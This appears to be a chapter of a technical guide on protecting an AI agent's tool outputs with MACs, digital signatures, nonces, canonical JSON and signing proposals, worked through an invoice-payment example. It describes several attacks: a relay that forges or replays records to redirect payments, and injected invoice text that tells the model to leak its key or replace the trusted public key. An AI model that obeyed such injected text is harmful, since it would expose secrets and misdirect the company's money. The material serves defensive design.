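If a company uses one key for several tool servers, an attacker who breaks into one can forge outputs from the others. For example, if its invoice and weather servers share a key, an attacker who breaks into the weather server, which probably has weaker security, can create a valid tag for a false invoice record. Svix, a company that sells webhook software, says that when a customer uses one secret for webhooks to both a billing system and a marketing system, the billing system becomes only as safe as the marketing system. A tool provider that gave all its customers the same key would be at even greater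 risk, because each customer could forge the provider's answers to all the others.

Each pair of host program and tool server needs its own key. Three host programs that each use 20 tool servers need 60 keys, which is tedious but manageable for one company. A public tool with a hundred thousand customers has to store a hundred thousand keys and can't reuse one customer's tag for another, even if both receive the same data.

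The MAC key must never travel with the traffic it protects. Both sides already have the API key, the credential that a client sends to identify itself, but it is unsuitable as the MAC key if the client sends it through the relay with each request. The relay can then read the key and use it to compute tags.

### Keeping the key away from the model

The host program verifies the tags, so the model doesn't need the key. A developer might still put the key in the model's instructions and ask it to check the tags. The key would then go to the model's provider and through any relay in front of the model, and often into logs. An attacker who can't read any of these might still get the key through prompt injection, by placing text in an invoice that tells the model to include the key in its next tool call. The model might refuse, but keeping the key out of its instructions avoids relying on that.

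The key can also end up in the model's context by accident. The usual advice for webhooks is to keep the secret on the server, outside the program's code. OpenAI, which signs its webhooks, suggests an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program. This works well for an ordinary web server, but an agent that can run shell commands may be able to print its environment variables, and the output goes into the model's context. The same is true of any configuration file the agent can read.

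A safer design keeps the key in a separate process that the agent's tools can't inspect. The host program sends this process an output and its tag, and the process returns only "valid" or "invalid". The process shouldn't compute tags on request, because anyone who tricked the agent into calling that function could get a false output tagged without learning the key.

StackOne, a company that connects software services, warns customers that anyone with their signing secret for OpenAI's webhooks can impersonate OpenAI to their server. A customer whose secret leaks therefore has to replace it everywhere. Stripe lets customers either cancel the old secret immediately or keep it active for up to 24 hours while they switch over, with Stripe sending one tag per secret. If an attacker already has the old secret, the customer should cancel it immediately, even if some genuine messages fail verification.

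Checks that the host program made while the key was still secret remain valid after a leak. But the company can no longer use the tags stored with its answers to tell which answers were genuine, because anyone with the key could have made those tags.

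## Digital signatures and what a public key lets others check

With a MAC, everyone who can check an answer can also forge one. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The tool server signs each answer with a private key that it shares with nobody, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The company can give the public key to its gateway, its auditors and all its agents, and none of them can use it to sign a false account number.

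A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

- Key generation produces a private key and a public key that belong together.
- Signing takes the private key and a message and returns a signature.
- Verification takes the public key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects.

The two keys are mathematically related, but computing the private key from the public key must be infeasible.

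This arrangement needs fewer keys than a MAC does. The company with three host programs and 20 tool servers needs 20 key pairs instead of 60 MAC keys. A public tool needs only one pair, and it can send the same signed answer to all its customers.

The agent's computer also no longer holds a secret key that could leak. An attacker who tricks the agent into printing the public key learns nothing useful, but one who replaces it with his own could get forged outputs accepted. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to edit the file where the host program stores the public key, and an attacker could inject text into an invoice telling the agent to put his key there. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires protection against substitution, even though the key may be public. It notes that anyone with a key pair can sign a message and claim that the President of the United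 States signed it. The host program has to get the right key from a trusted source, and it needs a way to find out when that key should no longer be trusted.

Verification can fail even when the data is correct, for example because an honest relay reordered two fields or the host program has an outdated key. The host program should still refuse to pay, because it has no evidence of where the answer came from.

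### The forgery game with a public key

The forgery game is the same as for MACs, except that the attacker also receives the public key at the start. He can get signatures on any messages he likes, and he wins if he produces a valid signature on a message he has not submitted for signing.

An attacker who has the public key can test forged signatures on their own computer and send only one that works. Signatures must therefore be long enough to make guessing infeasible even when nobody can count or limit the attempts. By contrast, a MAC verifier can count failed attempts and retire the key after too many, which is why some systems can use short tags.

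Unlike the one-message MAC, a signature scheme cannot be safe against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Such an attacker could use the public key to check every possible signature until one passes.

### A signature computed by hand

RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is one of the three kinds of signature that NIST's standard approves. A toy version needs only small numbers. The server publishes n = 55 and e = 3 and keeps d = 27 secret. It then works as follows:

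- To sign a digest x, compute x²⁷ mod 55.
- To verify a signature s, compute s³ mod 55 and compare the result with the digest.

Suppose a hash function with outputs from 0 to 54 gives the digest 8 for the true answer about INV-1042. The server raises 8 to the power of 27 and divides by 55. The remainder, 2, is the signature. The host program hashes the answer, gets 8, and cubes the signature. Since 2³ = 8, it accepts the answer.

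A relay now replaces ACCT-1111 with ACCT-9999, which changes the answer's digest to 13. If the relay forwards the old signature, the host program compares 13 with 2³ = 8 and rejects the answer. To forge a valid signature, the relay must find a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 55. The quick way to find one is to compute 13²⁷ mod 55, which requires d.

Verification works because cubing undoes signing. Signing x and then cubing the result gives x⁸¹. The modulus 55 is 5 × 11, and for any x that is not a multiple of 5 or 11, raising x to the power of (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 55. Since 81 = 40 + 40 + 1, x⁸¹ leaves the same remainder as x. This is also true when x is a multiple of 5 or 11.

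This toy example offers no security. Anyone can factor 55 into 5 and 11, compute (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, and find a number d such that 3d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. The relay can even skip these steps and cube 1, 2, 3 and so on, keeping the remainder after dividing by 55. This gives 1, 8, 27, 9, 15, 51 and 13, so it finds the signature 7 on its seventh try.

In practice, n is far too large for either attack. NIST requires n to be at least 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits, and to be the product of two secret primes of equal length. No known method can factor such a number on ordinary computers in any useful time. NIST also requires e to be greater than 65,536, which rules out the toy example's exponent of 3.

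### Why the server signs a digest

An attacker can forge a toy signature without factoring anything by choosing the signature first. He picks 3 and cubes it to get 27, so 3 is a valid signature for 27, although the key holder never signed it. If the server signed messages directly, this would be an existential forgery of the message "27".

He can also combine signatures he has already seen. The digest 8 has the signature 2, and the digest 13 has the signature 7. Multiplying the signatures gives 14, and multiplying the digests gives 104, which leaves a remainder of 49. 14³ = 2744 also leaves a remainder of 49, so 14 is a valid signature for 49.

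Hashing the message before signing stops both attacks. To use the signature 3, the attacker must find a message whose digest is 27, which is called the preimage problem. This would take about 55 tries with the toy hash, which has only 55 outputs, but about 2²⁵⁶ with SHA-256. RSA signers also pad the digest to the full length of n in a fixed format, and a number the attacker gets by working backwards will almost never have that format.

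Signing a digest also lets RSA cover a message of any length, even though the calculation only works on numbers smaller than n. But the signature's security then depends on the hash, because if two messages have the same digest, a signature on one is valid for the other.

Suppose the relay's operator also sells goods to the company and can choose the text in the notes field of his invoices. If the server hashed its answers with MD5, he could search for two notes, one for his real invoice and one for a false record of INV-1042 that names ACCT-9999, that give the two complete records the same digest. When the agent looked up his invoice, the server would sign it. He could then attach that signature to the false record, which would pass verification.

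An attacker can search for collisions in an ordinary signature scheme's hash on his own computers, because the hash doesn't use a key. He can't do this with HMAC, which uses a secret key. SHA-256 makes the search infeasible. According to NIST, an RSA or ECDSA signature is only as strong as the weaker of its key and its hash function, so a longer key can't make up for a weak hash.

### Ed25519 and ECDSA

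Most new systems use elliptic curves instead of large products of primes, because the keys and signatures are much smaller. Points on such a curve can be added. A computer can quickly add s copies of a fixed public point B to get the point sB, even if s has 77 digits. Finding s from B and sB is infeasible on ordinary computers.

Ed25519, a popular choice, uses this as follows. The server derives a secret number s and a secret string t from its 32-byte private key and publishes the point A = sB as its public key. To sign a message m, it takes three steps:

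1. Hash t together with m to get a secret number r, and compute the point R = rB.
2. Compute h = SHA-512(R || A || m) and treat it as a number.
3. Compute S = r + h·s mod L, where L is the number of additions after which the multiples of B start to repeat.

The signature consists of R and S. The host program computes h from R, A and the message it received, and checks that SB = R + hA. A signature made with s passes because SB = (r + h·s)B = rB + h(sB) = R + hA. If the relay changes the account number, h changes too, and finding a matching S would require s.

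The formula for S has the same form as the one-message MAC, tag = a·m + b, with s in place of a and r in place of b. It also has the same weakness, since anyone who saw two different messages signed with the same r could solve for s. Ed25519 avoids this by computing r from the message and a secret, so different messages get different values of r.

*Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) notes that ordinary Ed25519 also stays secure even if someone can find collisions in its hash function. The signer puts R in front of the message before hashing, and an attacker can't know R until the signature exists, so can't prepare two colliding invoices in advance. A variant that hashes the message before signing lacks this protection.

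ECDSA is older and also widespread, usually with a curve called P-256. The signer hashes the message to get a number e, picks a fresh secret number k, and adds the curve's base point to itself k times. The horizontal coordinate of the result gives r. With the private key d, the other half of the signature is

s = k⁻¹(e + r·d) mod n,

where n is the number of additions after which the multiples of the base point start to repeat. If the signer uses the same k twice, anyone who sees both signatures can compute d. *Digital signatures*, a set of course notes, mentions the PlayStation 3 and Bitcoin wallets on Android among the systems that attackers broke this way. NIST also approves a version of ECDSA that computes k from the private key and the message, which is useful for devices without a good source of random numbers.

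Anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature (r, s) into another valid signature for the same message, (r, n − s). If a host program tries to catch repeated answers by remembering their signatures, a relay could get past the check by resending an answer with the second signature, though it couldn't use this to change the account number.

### Signature sizes and quantum computers

A large quantum computer could break RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 by computing the private key from the public key. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026), a draft published in March, reports that nobody is believed to have such a machine yet. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, but can't use a future machine to forge the signature on an invoice that a host program checks today. Such a machine would threaten public keys that people still trust when it exists, and signed records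 that a company keeps as evidence for many years.

ML-DSA, which NIST specified in *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), relies on a different mathematical problem, and cryptographers believe that it would withstand quantum computers. It should also pass a stricter version of the forgery game, in which the attacker wins even if he only finds a new signature for a message that the key holder has already signed. ECDSA fails that version. ML-DSA comes in three strengths, and its keys and signatures are much larger:

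| Algorithm | Public key, in bytes | Signature or tag, in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| HMAC with SHA-256 | none | 32 |
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 |
| ECDSA with P-256 | 33 | 64 |
| RSA with a 2,048-bit n | about 260 | 256 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |

The ECDSA figures are for the most compact formats. A common alternative adds six to eight bytes to the signature. Both Ed25519 and ECDSA with P-256 offer about 128 bits of security, so an attacker needs around 2¹²⁸ operations to break either one.

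An Ed25519 signature is a little shorter than the 88-byte invoice record it protects, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is more than 27 times as long as the record. The extra length matters little for a single payment but could matter for a tool that returns thousands of short readings, each with its own signature. The model doesn't have to read the signatures, because the host program can remove them after checking them.

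Ed25519 looks like the sensible choice for the invoice agent today, because the agent checks each answer within seconds and the company can replace the keys when it needs to. If the company must keep signed answers as evidence for decades, it has more reason to use ML-DSA now.

### Proof for a third party

If the company pays ACCT-9999 and takes the tool server's operator to court, the operator can't claim that the company signed the answer itself, because the company has only the public key. The operator could make that claim about a MAC, because both sides hold the same key. NIST calls this property of signatures non-repudiation, since the signer can't easily deny the signature later. The company must have kept the signature and the exact bytes of the answer. If it stored only the parsed fields, it may not be able to reproduce what the server signed.

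The company must also show that the public key belonged to the operator, which the signature can't prove. In the toy scheme, 2 is the server's signature on the digest 8. A fraudster can publish n = 115 and e = 7 as his own key and claim that 2 is his signature on the digest 13, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 115. NIST warns that someone could register a public key chosen in this way to fit an existing signature. Ed25519 and ML-DSA make this harder by including the public key in the data the signer hashes.

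Even if the court has the right public key, a valid signature proves only that someone signed these bytes with the operator's private key, so the operator can accept this and still deny responsibility.

The operator might say that a thief copied the key. The thief's signatures would look exactly like the operator's, so the court can't tell from the signature whether this is true, and a dishonest operator could invent a theft to escape an expensive mistake. The date inside the signed answer doesn't help, since a thief can write any date. A copy of the signature that an independent party received and dated before the reported theft would be better evidence. Operators can make theft harder by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs on request but never reveals the key. An intruder on the server could still ask the device to sign ACCT-9999, but only while he had access.

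If the operator's staff, a contractor and a hosting company all have copies of the private key, a signature shows that one of them made it, but not which one. NIST points out that when a trusted party generates a key pair for someone else, that party also knows the private key, and the owner has to trust it not to sign in the owner's name. A signature can identify a single signer only if one party alone has controlled the private key from the start.

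The operator might also admit that his server signed the answer, but say that an intruder controlled it at the time, or that a fraudster had tricked a clerk into changing the record. The signature is the same in all these cases, so who bears the loss depends on the contract and the law. A contract that makes the operator answerable for everything signed with his key until he reports it stolen would probably prevent most of these disputes.

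### Choosing between a hash, a MAC and a signature

| | Unkeyed hash | MAC | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can create the value? | Anyone | Anyone with the shared secret key | Anyone with the private key, ideally only the source |
| Who can check it? | Anyone | Anyone with the shared secret key | Anyone with the public key |
| Can an attacker recompute it for altered data? | Yes | Not without the secret key | Not without the private key |
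| Does it convince a third party? | No | No | Yes, if the third party accepts whose key it is and that nobody else had it |
| What must the receiver hold beforehand? | The true digest, from a channel the attacker can't alter | The secret key | The source's genuine public key |

A MAC is the better choice when two parties trust each other and nobody else needs to check the data. If the company runs both the invoice server and the host program, it can easily give both machines the same key, and it has no reason to prove to a court what its own server sent. HMAC produces a shorter check value than a signature and takes less computing time, although either usually takes well under a millisecond for a short record. HMAC also doesn't rely on factoring or elliptic curves, so the quantum attacks on RSA and Ed25519 don't apply to it.

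Some providers may also prefer a MAC because outsiders can't use it to verify a record. If someone leaks a signed record of a customer's bank details, any reader can use the provider's public key to confirm that the record is genuine.

A signature is worth the extra bytes when the company buys the invoice tool from a provider with thousands of customers, or when it wants a gateway to check the tool's answers without being able to change them.

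## Binding a response to its request, its time and its full content

Suppose the invoice server signs every payee record, and the relay's operator is also one of the company's suppliers. When the agent requests INV-1042, the relay discards the server's answer and returns a record it saved last week for the operator's own invoice, INV-0977. That record contains ACCT-9999, and its signature is valid because the server signed it. Comparing the invoice numbers would catch the swap, but if no developer wrote that check, the record goes to the model, which must detect the mismatch itself.

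Models often act on tool results that belong to a different task. In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents unaltered results from another task, then checked whether the agent had acted on the wrong object. They tested 168 combinations of model, agent framework and type of task, with ten trials each, and agents acted on the wrong object in 65% of trials on average. In 13 of the 24 banking combinations, they did so in all ten trials. Averages for single models ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5 to 97% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

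These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. In an email test whose instructions the paper prints, the user told the agent that it could act on an approval already visible in the session. The tool results were unsigned, but signing alone would not have helped, because they were all genuine.

Results can also reach the wrong client even when there is no attacker. Zhi and colleagues cite CVE-2026-25536, a flaw in MCP's TypeScript library that could deliver one client's response to another.

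### The signed envelope

To prevent the swap, the server can sign an envelope that contains the record along with facts about the call:

```json
{
  "request": "sha256:5b1f…",
  "nonce": "q7Xv…",
  "issued": "2026-10-07T09:30:00Z",
  "recipient": "customer-381",
  "tool": "invoices.example/production/get_invoice",
  "status": "success",
  "output": {
    "invoice": "INV-1042",
    "payee": "Northfield Paper",
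    "account": "ACCT-1111",
    "amount": 4800.00
  }
}
```

The host program verifies the signature and then compares each field with what it expects. A field that nobody compares gives no protection.

- `output` holds the whole record, so the relay can't change the account number. If the answer also contains an unsigned text copy of the record, as MCP answers may, the host program should discard that copy.
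- `request` is a digest of the tool call as the server received it. The host program hashes the call it sent and compares. This catches the answer about INV-0977, and it also catches a relay that changes the invoice number on the way to the server.
- `status` shows whether the call succeeded. If a payment goes through and the relay changes "success" to "error", the agent may pay again.
- `tool` identifies the service that ran the call. Suppose the provider uses one key for its live server and its test server, where anyone can create invoices. The relay could send an unchanged request to the test server and get a signed answer with any account number he has entered there.
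- `recipient` names the customer. Suppose the relay's operator is also a customer of the tool provider and has his own invoice INV-1042 on file, payable to ACCT-9999. He copies the company's request, including its nonce, and sends it with his own API key. The server signs a genuine answer from his records, and every field is right except the recipient. The server must take this name from the API key it checked, because the operator could copy a name from the request.

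*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a similar signed receipt, with an action type, hashes of the input and output, a status and a timestamp. An agent's owner can use these receipts to review what the agent did. A host program also needs a nonce before acting on the answer, but the required fields don't include one.

### Why a timestamp alone permits replay

Suppose the host program accepts any signed answer less than five minutes old, and the agent checks that an invoice is unpaid before paying it. The relay's operator has sent the company an invoice.

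1. At 09:00, the agent asks about the invoice, and the server signs the answer "unpaid". The relay keeps a copy.
2. At 09:01, the agent pays.
3. At 09:03, a second agent checks the same invoice. The relay returns the copy from 09:00.

The copy is three minutes old and matches both the question and the customer, so the second agent accepts it and pays the operator again. A shorter window gives the relay less time to reuse a copy, but a ten-second window would also reject genuine answers whenever the server's clock runs more than ten seconds behind.

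The host program could remember the answers it has accepted and refuse repeats, but the relay could still hold back an answer until the program times out, then deliver it in reply to a later request.

A nonce prevents an attacker from replaying a recorded answer that is still recent enough to pass a timestamp check. The host program generates a random number, the nonce, stores it with the pending call and sends it with the request. The server copies the nonce into the envelope before signing. The host program accepts an answer only if its nonce matches the pending call, and then deletes the nonce so that it can't match again. A recorded answer contains an old nonce, so the host program rejects it even if it is only one second old.

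*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving how a provider computed a model's answer, requires the client to pick a fresh nonce of at least 128 bits for each request. With 128 random bits, the chance that any two of four billion requests share a nonce is about 2⁻⁶⁵. The client has to choose the nonce because a replayed answer would already contain any nonce the server had chosen. The `id` in a JSON-RPC message is a poor substitute because a client that counts from 1 in every session reuses the same ids.

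Zhi and colleagues tested a related defence: a gateway that delivered a result only if its identifier matched the call in progress. The error rate fell to zero in the five settings they tried, and the gateway didn't block any legitimate actions. A check that compared only the object, such as the file or invoice, caught results about the wrong object but never caught old results about the right object that led the agent to repeat an action.

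Another test let the model judge a result's age. Labelling very old results as old cut the error rate from 100% to 60%, but labelling moderately old results made no difference. The host program should therefore do this check too.

The issue time remains useful where there is no request to carry a nonce, as with webhooks, and for stored answers that someone examines later. A nonce also stops a relay from serving one signed answer to many customers, so each request needs its own call to the server. That extra call is worth it for a payment, but a cached copy with a signed expiry date would be fine for a list of public holidays.

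### Signing raw bytes or a canonical form

Like a digest or a MAC tag, a signature on the exact bytes fails if an honest relay reorders two fields. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, define a canonical form that both sides can compute for themselves. The rules remove spaces between the parts of the JSON, sort the field names, give every number and string a single spelling, and encode the result in UTF-8. For example,

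`{"payee": "Northfield Paper", "amount": 4800.00}`

becomes

`{"amount":4800,"payee":"Northfield Paper"}`.

The server signs the canonical version of the response and can send the original. A relay can then reorder the fields or write 4800.00 as 4800 without breaking the signature, but changing the amount to 480.00 still breaks it.

Both sides must use the same canonical form. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which person authorised an agent, uses RFC 8785, which leaves the "ü" in a supplier called Müller unchanged. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a proposal for auditing agents, escapes such letters, turning "ü" into `\u00fc`. The same name therefore produces different bytes, and a signature made under one scheme fails under the other. RFC 8785 also doesn't normalise text inside strings, so a relay that reformats the text copy of the record in an MCP answer will break the signature.

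The host program has to canonicalise a message before it can check the signature, so an attacker can make it waste computation on junk messages. Sorting a few JSON fields takes little computation. Some digital credentials use a more elaborate format for linked data, and *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026) notes that canonicalising it can be the most computationally intensive step of signing.

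The server can avoid canonicalisation by encoding the record as a string that relays don't alter. JSON Web Signature, an older standard, does this with base64url, which uses only letters, digits and two punctuation marks. The 88-byte invoice record becomes 118 characters. The host program verifies the string, decodes it and reads the account number from the decoded bytes, so it uses the same data it verified. The encoded record is hard for people and relays to read, but if the server adds a readable copy, some program may use that copy instead.

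The packed string looks safer for a new tool server, while canonicalisation suits existing APIs because their clients already expect ordinary JSON. Luo and colleagues narrow the problem by signing only the parts of a model's answer that an agent executes.

### Duplicate names and large integers

Canonicalisation is risky when two programs read the same JSON differently. Suppose the relay inserts a second `account` field in front of the real one:

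`{"account":"ACCT-9999","account":"ACCT-1111","amount":4800}`

Many parsers, including the ones built into JavaScript and Python, keep the last value when a key is repeated. If the verifier uses one of these, it reads only ACCT-1111, computes the canonical form that the server signed, and accepts the message. If the payment code then parses the original message with a library that keeps the first value, it pays ACCT-9999.

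RFC 8785 forbids duplicate names and requires a program to check for them before acting on signed data. But the RFC's sample code canonicalises an object that has already been parsed, and JavaScript's parser drops duplicates, so the check has to run on the incoming text. *vr-jcs*, a small Rust library, has a separate strict function that rejects duplicates and checks numbers when it parses untrusted JSON.

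Large integers can cause the same problem. JavaScript stores numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ = 9007199254740992, but not 9007199254740993. A JavaScript program that parses 9007199254740993 rounds it to 9007199254740992 without warning. Both numbers then have the canonical form `9007199254740992`, so a signature on one is valid for the other.

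Read strictly, RFC 8785 (Rundgren et al.) requires a program to reject 9007199254740993 instead of rounding it, because numbers must be expressible as doubles. However, the RFC's own example converts 333333333.33333329 to 333333333.3333333, so a developer could reasonably conclude that rounding is acceptable. A canonicaliser that runs after an ordinary parser can't enforce the strict reading anyway, because it doesn't receive the original digits.

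Suppose account numbers are plain integers and the server signs a record with account 9007199254740992. The relay changes the last digit to 3. A gateway written in JavaScript rounds the number back to the signed value, so the signature check passes and the gateway forwards the message as it arrived. The host program, written in Python, reads integers exactly and pays account 9007199254740993.

The attacker needs an account whose number rounds to the same double. Only these two integers round to 9007199254740992, but the gaps between doubles widen as numbers grow, and near 9 × 10¹⁷ about 128 integers round to each double. An attacker who can open many accounts might get a suitable number.

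Writing account numbers as strings removes the problem, and Rundgren and colleagues require strings for numbers that don't fit. The host program should also parse the message only once and take the account number from the object it verified.

### HTTP Message Signatures

Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024), in *HTTP Message Signatures*, also known as RFC 9421, define a general web standard for signing chosen parts of an HTTP message. The signer lists the parts, writes one line for each, and signs the resulting text with a digital signature or a MAC. For the answer about INV-1042, the text might be:

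```
"@status": 200
"content-digest": sha-256=:…:
"@authority";req: invoices.example
"@path";req: /mcp
"content-digest";req: sha-256=:…:
"@signature-params": ("@status" "content-digest" "@authority";req "@path";req "content-digest";req);created=1791365400;expires=1791365700;nonce="q7Xv…";keyid="invoice-2026"
```

The mark `req` means the value comes from the request. The host program must therefore keep its request until the response arrives, and verification fails if a relay changed any covered part of the request on the way to the server. The last line contains the list of covered parts, the times and the nonce, so the signature protects those too. A client can supply its own nonce in the header it uses to request a signature.

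This covers most of the envelope. It has no field for the recipient, but the server could add the request's `Authorization` header to the list, which would tie the response to the credential the customer sent.

The standard tolerates many changes that relays make, such as reordering headers or converting the message to another version of HTTP. But a signature covers the body only through the `Content-Digest` header, and changing even one byte of the body makes that digest wrong. The verifier must recompute the digest from the body it received. If it checks only the signature, an attacker can replace the body and leave the old digest in place.

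For MCP, the digest of the request body is essential because all tool calls to a server can go to the same path, and the invoice number is in the body. If the client doesn't send a `Content-Digest` header with its request, the server can't cover that header in its signature, so the signature doesn't tie the answer to INV-1042.

A valid signature may cover only a small part of a response. If the server signs its routine status messages over `@status` alone, the relay can attach that signature to any response with status 200, including a false invoice record. The host program therefore needs its own list of response parts that every signature must cover.

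The verifier should also fix the algorithm in advance. Backman and colleagues describe an attacker who uses the server's public RSA key as an HMAC key to compute a tag, then labels the result as HMAC. A verifier that accepts this label runs the HMAC check with the same public key, and the tag matches.

If the client signs its requests, it is unsafe for the server's signature to cover the client's signature instead of the request, because an attacker can choose a key to fit an existing signature, as the fraudster with n = 115 did. An attacker could intercept the company's request and send the server a different one that has the same signature value under his own key. The server's answer to his request would then appear to answer the company's.

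### Request commitments in AEX

*AEX*, which Yongjie Guan proposed in March 2026, signs JSON objects rather than HTTP messages. Guan describes a first version for chat requests in OpenAI's format. A tool server could use the same method but would need its own rules for attaching the signature.

The client adds a field called `attestation` to its request, and the server adds one to its response, containing the digests and an Ed25519 signature. The rest of the JSON stays as it was. To tie the answer to the request, both sides compute

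request_commit = SHA-256(AEX-REQ-V1 || JCS(mode, selected fields, nonce)),

apart from some separators. The fixed label AEX-REQ-V1 prevents anyone from passing off a request digest as a digest of something else, since responses, chunks and receipts each have their own label. The server uses the request it received, the client uses the one it sent, and the client rejects the answer if the results differ.

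The client chooses one of three modes. Suppose its request has two fields, `tool` and `invoice`, and the gateway routinely adds a `trace` field for its logs. Suppose the server also accepts an optional `as_of` field for retrieving the record as it stood on an earlier date. An attacker could insert `as_of` to get a signed record of an account that Northfield Paper has since closed.

| Mode | What the digest covers | If the gateway adds `trace` | If the attacker adds `as_of` |
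|---|---|---|---|
| `full` | The whole request | Rejected | Rejected |
| `top_level_exclude`, listing `trace` | Everything except `trace` | Accepted | Rejected |
| `top_level_include`, listing `tool` and `invoice` | Only those two fields | Accepted | Accepted |
| `top_level_include`, listing `tool`, `invoice` and `as_of` | Those fields, and the absence of `as_of` | Accepted | Rejected |

In the last row, the client's digest includes an `absent_fields` list containing `as_of`. The server did receive an `as_of` field, so it computes a different digest. HTTP Message Signatures can't cover a field's absence in this way, because the standard treats a missing listed header as an error.

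The protection works only if the client knows `as_of` exists. If the provider later adds another option, a client in `top_level_include` mode won't list it. It seems safer to list the few fields a gateway may add and protect the rest than to list the fields that matter.

AEX makes the nonce, issue time and expiry time optional. Without them, an old answer to the same request still verifies, so a payment agent should require a nonce. The example attestations also have no recipient field. An invoice server needs that field, though it matters little for a chat model that gives every customer the same service.

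### A stream with a chunk deleted, reordered or cut off

For an ordinary response, AEX hashes the whole object in canonical form, without the `attestation` field. Models usually send their answers in small pieces, and an attacker could drop or rearrange these even if the server signed each one. AEX therefore links the pieces in a chain. If C_i is the i-th chunk, the digests are

H_i = SHA-256(AEX-CHUNK-V1 || i || JCS(C_i))

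chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i−1) || H_i).

The starting value, chain_0, is a hash of the request commitment, so the same chunks give a different final value for a different request. The server signs that final value and sends it with the last chunk.

Suppose an attacker now controls ACCT-0500, which used to belong to Northfield Paper, and the response has three chunks:

1. "ACCT-0500 opened"
2. "ACCT-0500 closed"
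3. "ACCT-1111 opened"

To follow the arithmetic by hand, replace the chunks with the numbers 12, 30 and 7, and let chain_0 be 5. Instead of SHA-256, use H_i = i × C_i and chain_i = 10 × chain_(i−1) + H_i, both modulo 97. The server computes

- chain_1 = 10 × 5 + 12 = 62
- chain_2 = 10 × 62 + 60 = 680, which leaves a remainder of 1
- chain_3 = 10 × 1 + 21 = 31

and signs 31.

If the relay deletes the second chunk, ACCT-0500 appears to still be open. The host program receives 12 and 7 and computes 62, then 10 × 62 + 14 = 634, which leaves a remainder of 52 instead of 31.

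If the relay swaps the first two chunks, ACCT-0500 appears to have been reopened. The host program computes 80, 48 and finally 16.

If the relay cuts the stream after the first chunk, ACCT-0500 is the only account left, and the host program has the value 62 but no signature for it. The relay could copy the signature from the third chunk to the first, but that signature is on 31, not 62.

If the relay attaches the unchanged stream to another request, with chain_0 = 6, the result is 61. An attacker could defeat this toy chain by choosing a false chunk that produces the expected sum, but finding such a chunk is infeasible with SHA-256.

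The host program can't verify anything until the final signature arrives. For long answers, the server may also sign intermediate values, which AEX calls checkpoints. A checkpoint proves that the chunks so far are genuine, but in this example an agent that acted on the first chunk alone would send the money to ACCT-0500. AEX uses different status codes for a complete answer, a verified beginning and a stream that broke off, and an agent should pay only when it receives the code for a complete answer.

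If an MCP tool result arrives as a single JSON object, even at the end of a stream, the server can sign that object as an ordinary response without any of this.

### Receipts for authorised changes

Some gateways are allowed to change messages. In AEX, a gateway that changes a message signs a receipt containing the message's digest before and after the change and a label for the rule it applied.

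Suppose the agent asks for "INV1042" and the gateway corrects this to "INV-1042". The client's request has digest A, and the corrected request has digest B. The gateway signs a receipt recording the change from A to B, and the server attests that it answered B. The client accepts the response if it trusts the gateway's key and the receipts link its own A to the server's B. Every step must use the same mode and nonce, so a gateway can't switch to a looser mode.

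Changes to the answer work similarly. When the gateway removes a clerk's phone number from the record, it signs a receipt linking the digest of the original, which the server signed, to the digest of the shortened record. The client can recompute only the second digest, because it never sees the original. A gateway with permission to remove phone numbers could therefore also replace the account number, and every signature would still verify. The receipts would at least show the company which gateway had changed the record.

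AEX doesn't allow checkpoints on a stream that a gateway has rewritten, because a checkpoint covers the server's own chunks and the client may receive different ones.

### Tests of the AEX prototype

Guan wrote a prototype in TypeScript and tested it on one computer, with a gateway, two proxies and a program that imitated a model provider. All 29 unit tests, 25 tests of the whole system and 6 browser tests passed. They included altered requests, tampered answers and streams that broke off. Guan then timed five kinds of successful request, with 20 runs each, and the gateway verified all 100 responses. These are the median times in milliseconds:

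| Request | Verification at the gateway | Complete response at the client |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 0.495 | 2.287 |
| Stream with checkpoints | 0.843 | 243.371 |
| Two authorised changes to the request | 0.952 | 2.609 |
| One authorised change to an ordinary response | 0.710 | 2.225 |
| One authorised change to a stream | 1.491 | 243.028 |

The streams took far longer because the mock provider paused twice for 120 milliseconds to make the chunks easier to observe. In each run with authorised changes, the gateway also fetched two or three public keys, which a working system could store instead of fetching every time.

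Verification took less than 1.5 milliseconds in every case, which is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a model. All five kinds of request used AEX, so the figures don't measure how much time it added. They also don't measure how it would perform over a real network or under heavy load.

The tests also used only one implementation in one language. Guan lists shared test cases for different languages as future work. Without them, a Python client and a TypeScript server could compute different canonical forms for the same invoice, and the prototype's tests would not reveal the mismatch.

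## Keys, unsigned servers and signing proposals for the Model Context Protocol

Every signature check so far has relied on the host program already having the invoice server's genuine public key. If a relay can supply the key along with the answer, it can substitute its own key. In the toy RSA scheme, the server's public key is n = 55 and e = 3, and the false answer naming ACCT-9999 has the digest 13. The relay's operator makes a key pair with n = 51, e = 3 and the private exponent 11. He signs the false answer by computing 13¹¹ mod 51 = 4, then sends the answer, the signature and his public key. The host program cubes 4 to get 64, divides by 51 and gets a remainder of 13, which matches the digest, so it accepts the false answer.

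A key that arrives with the answer is therefore as useless as a digest that does. The host program has to get the key from somewhere the relay can't write to.

### How the host program learns the server's key

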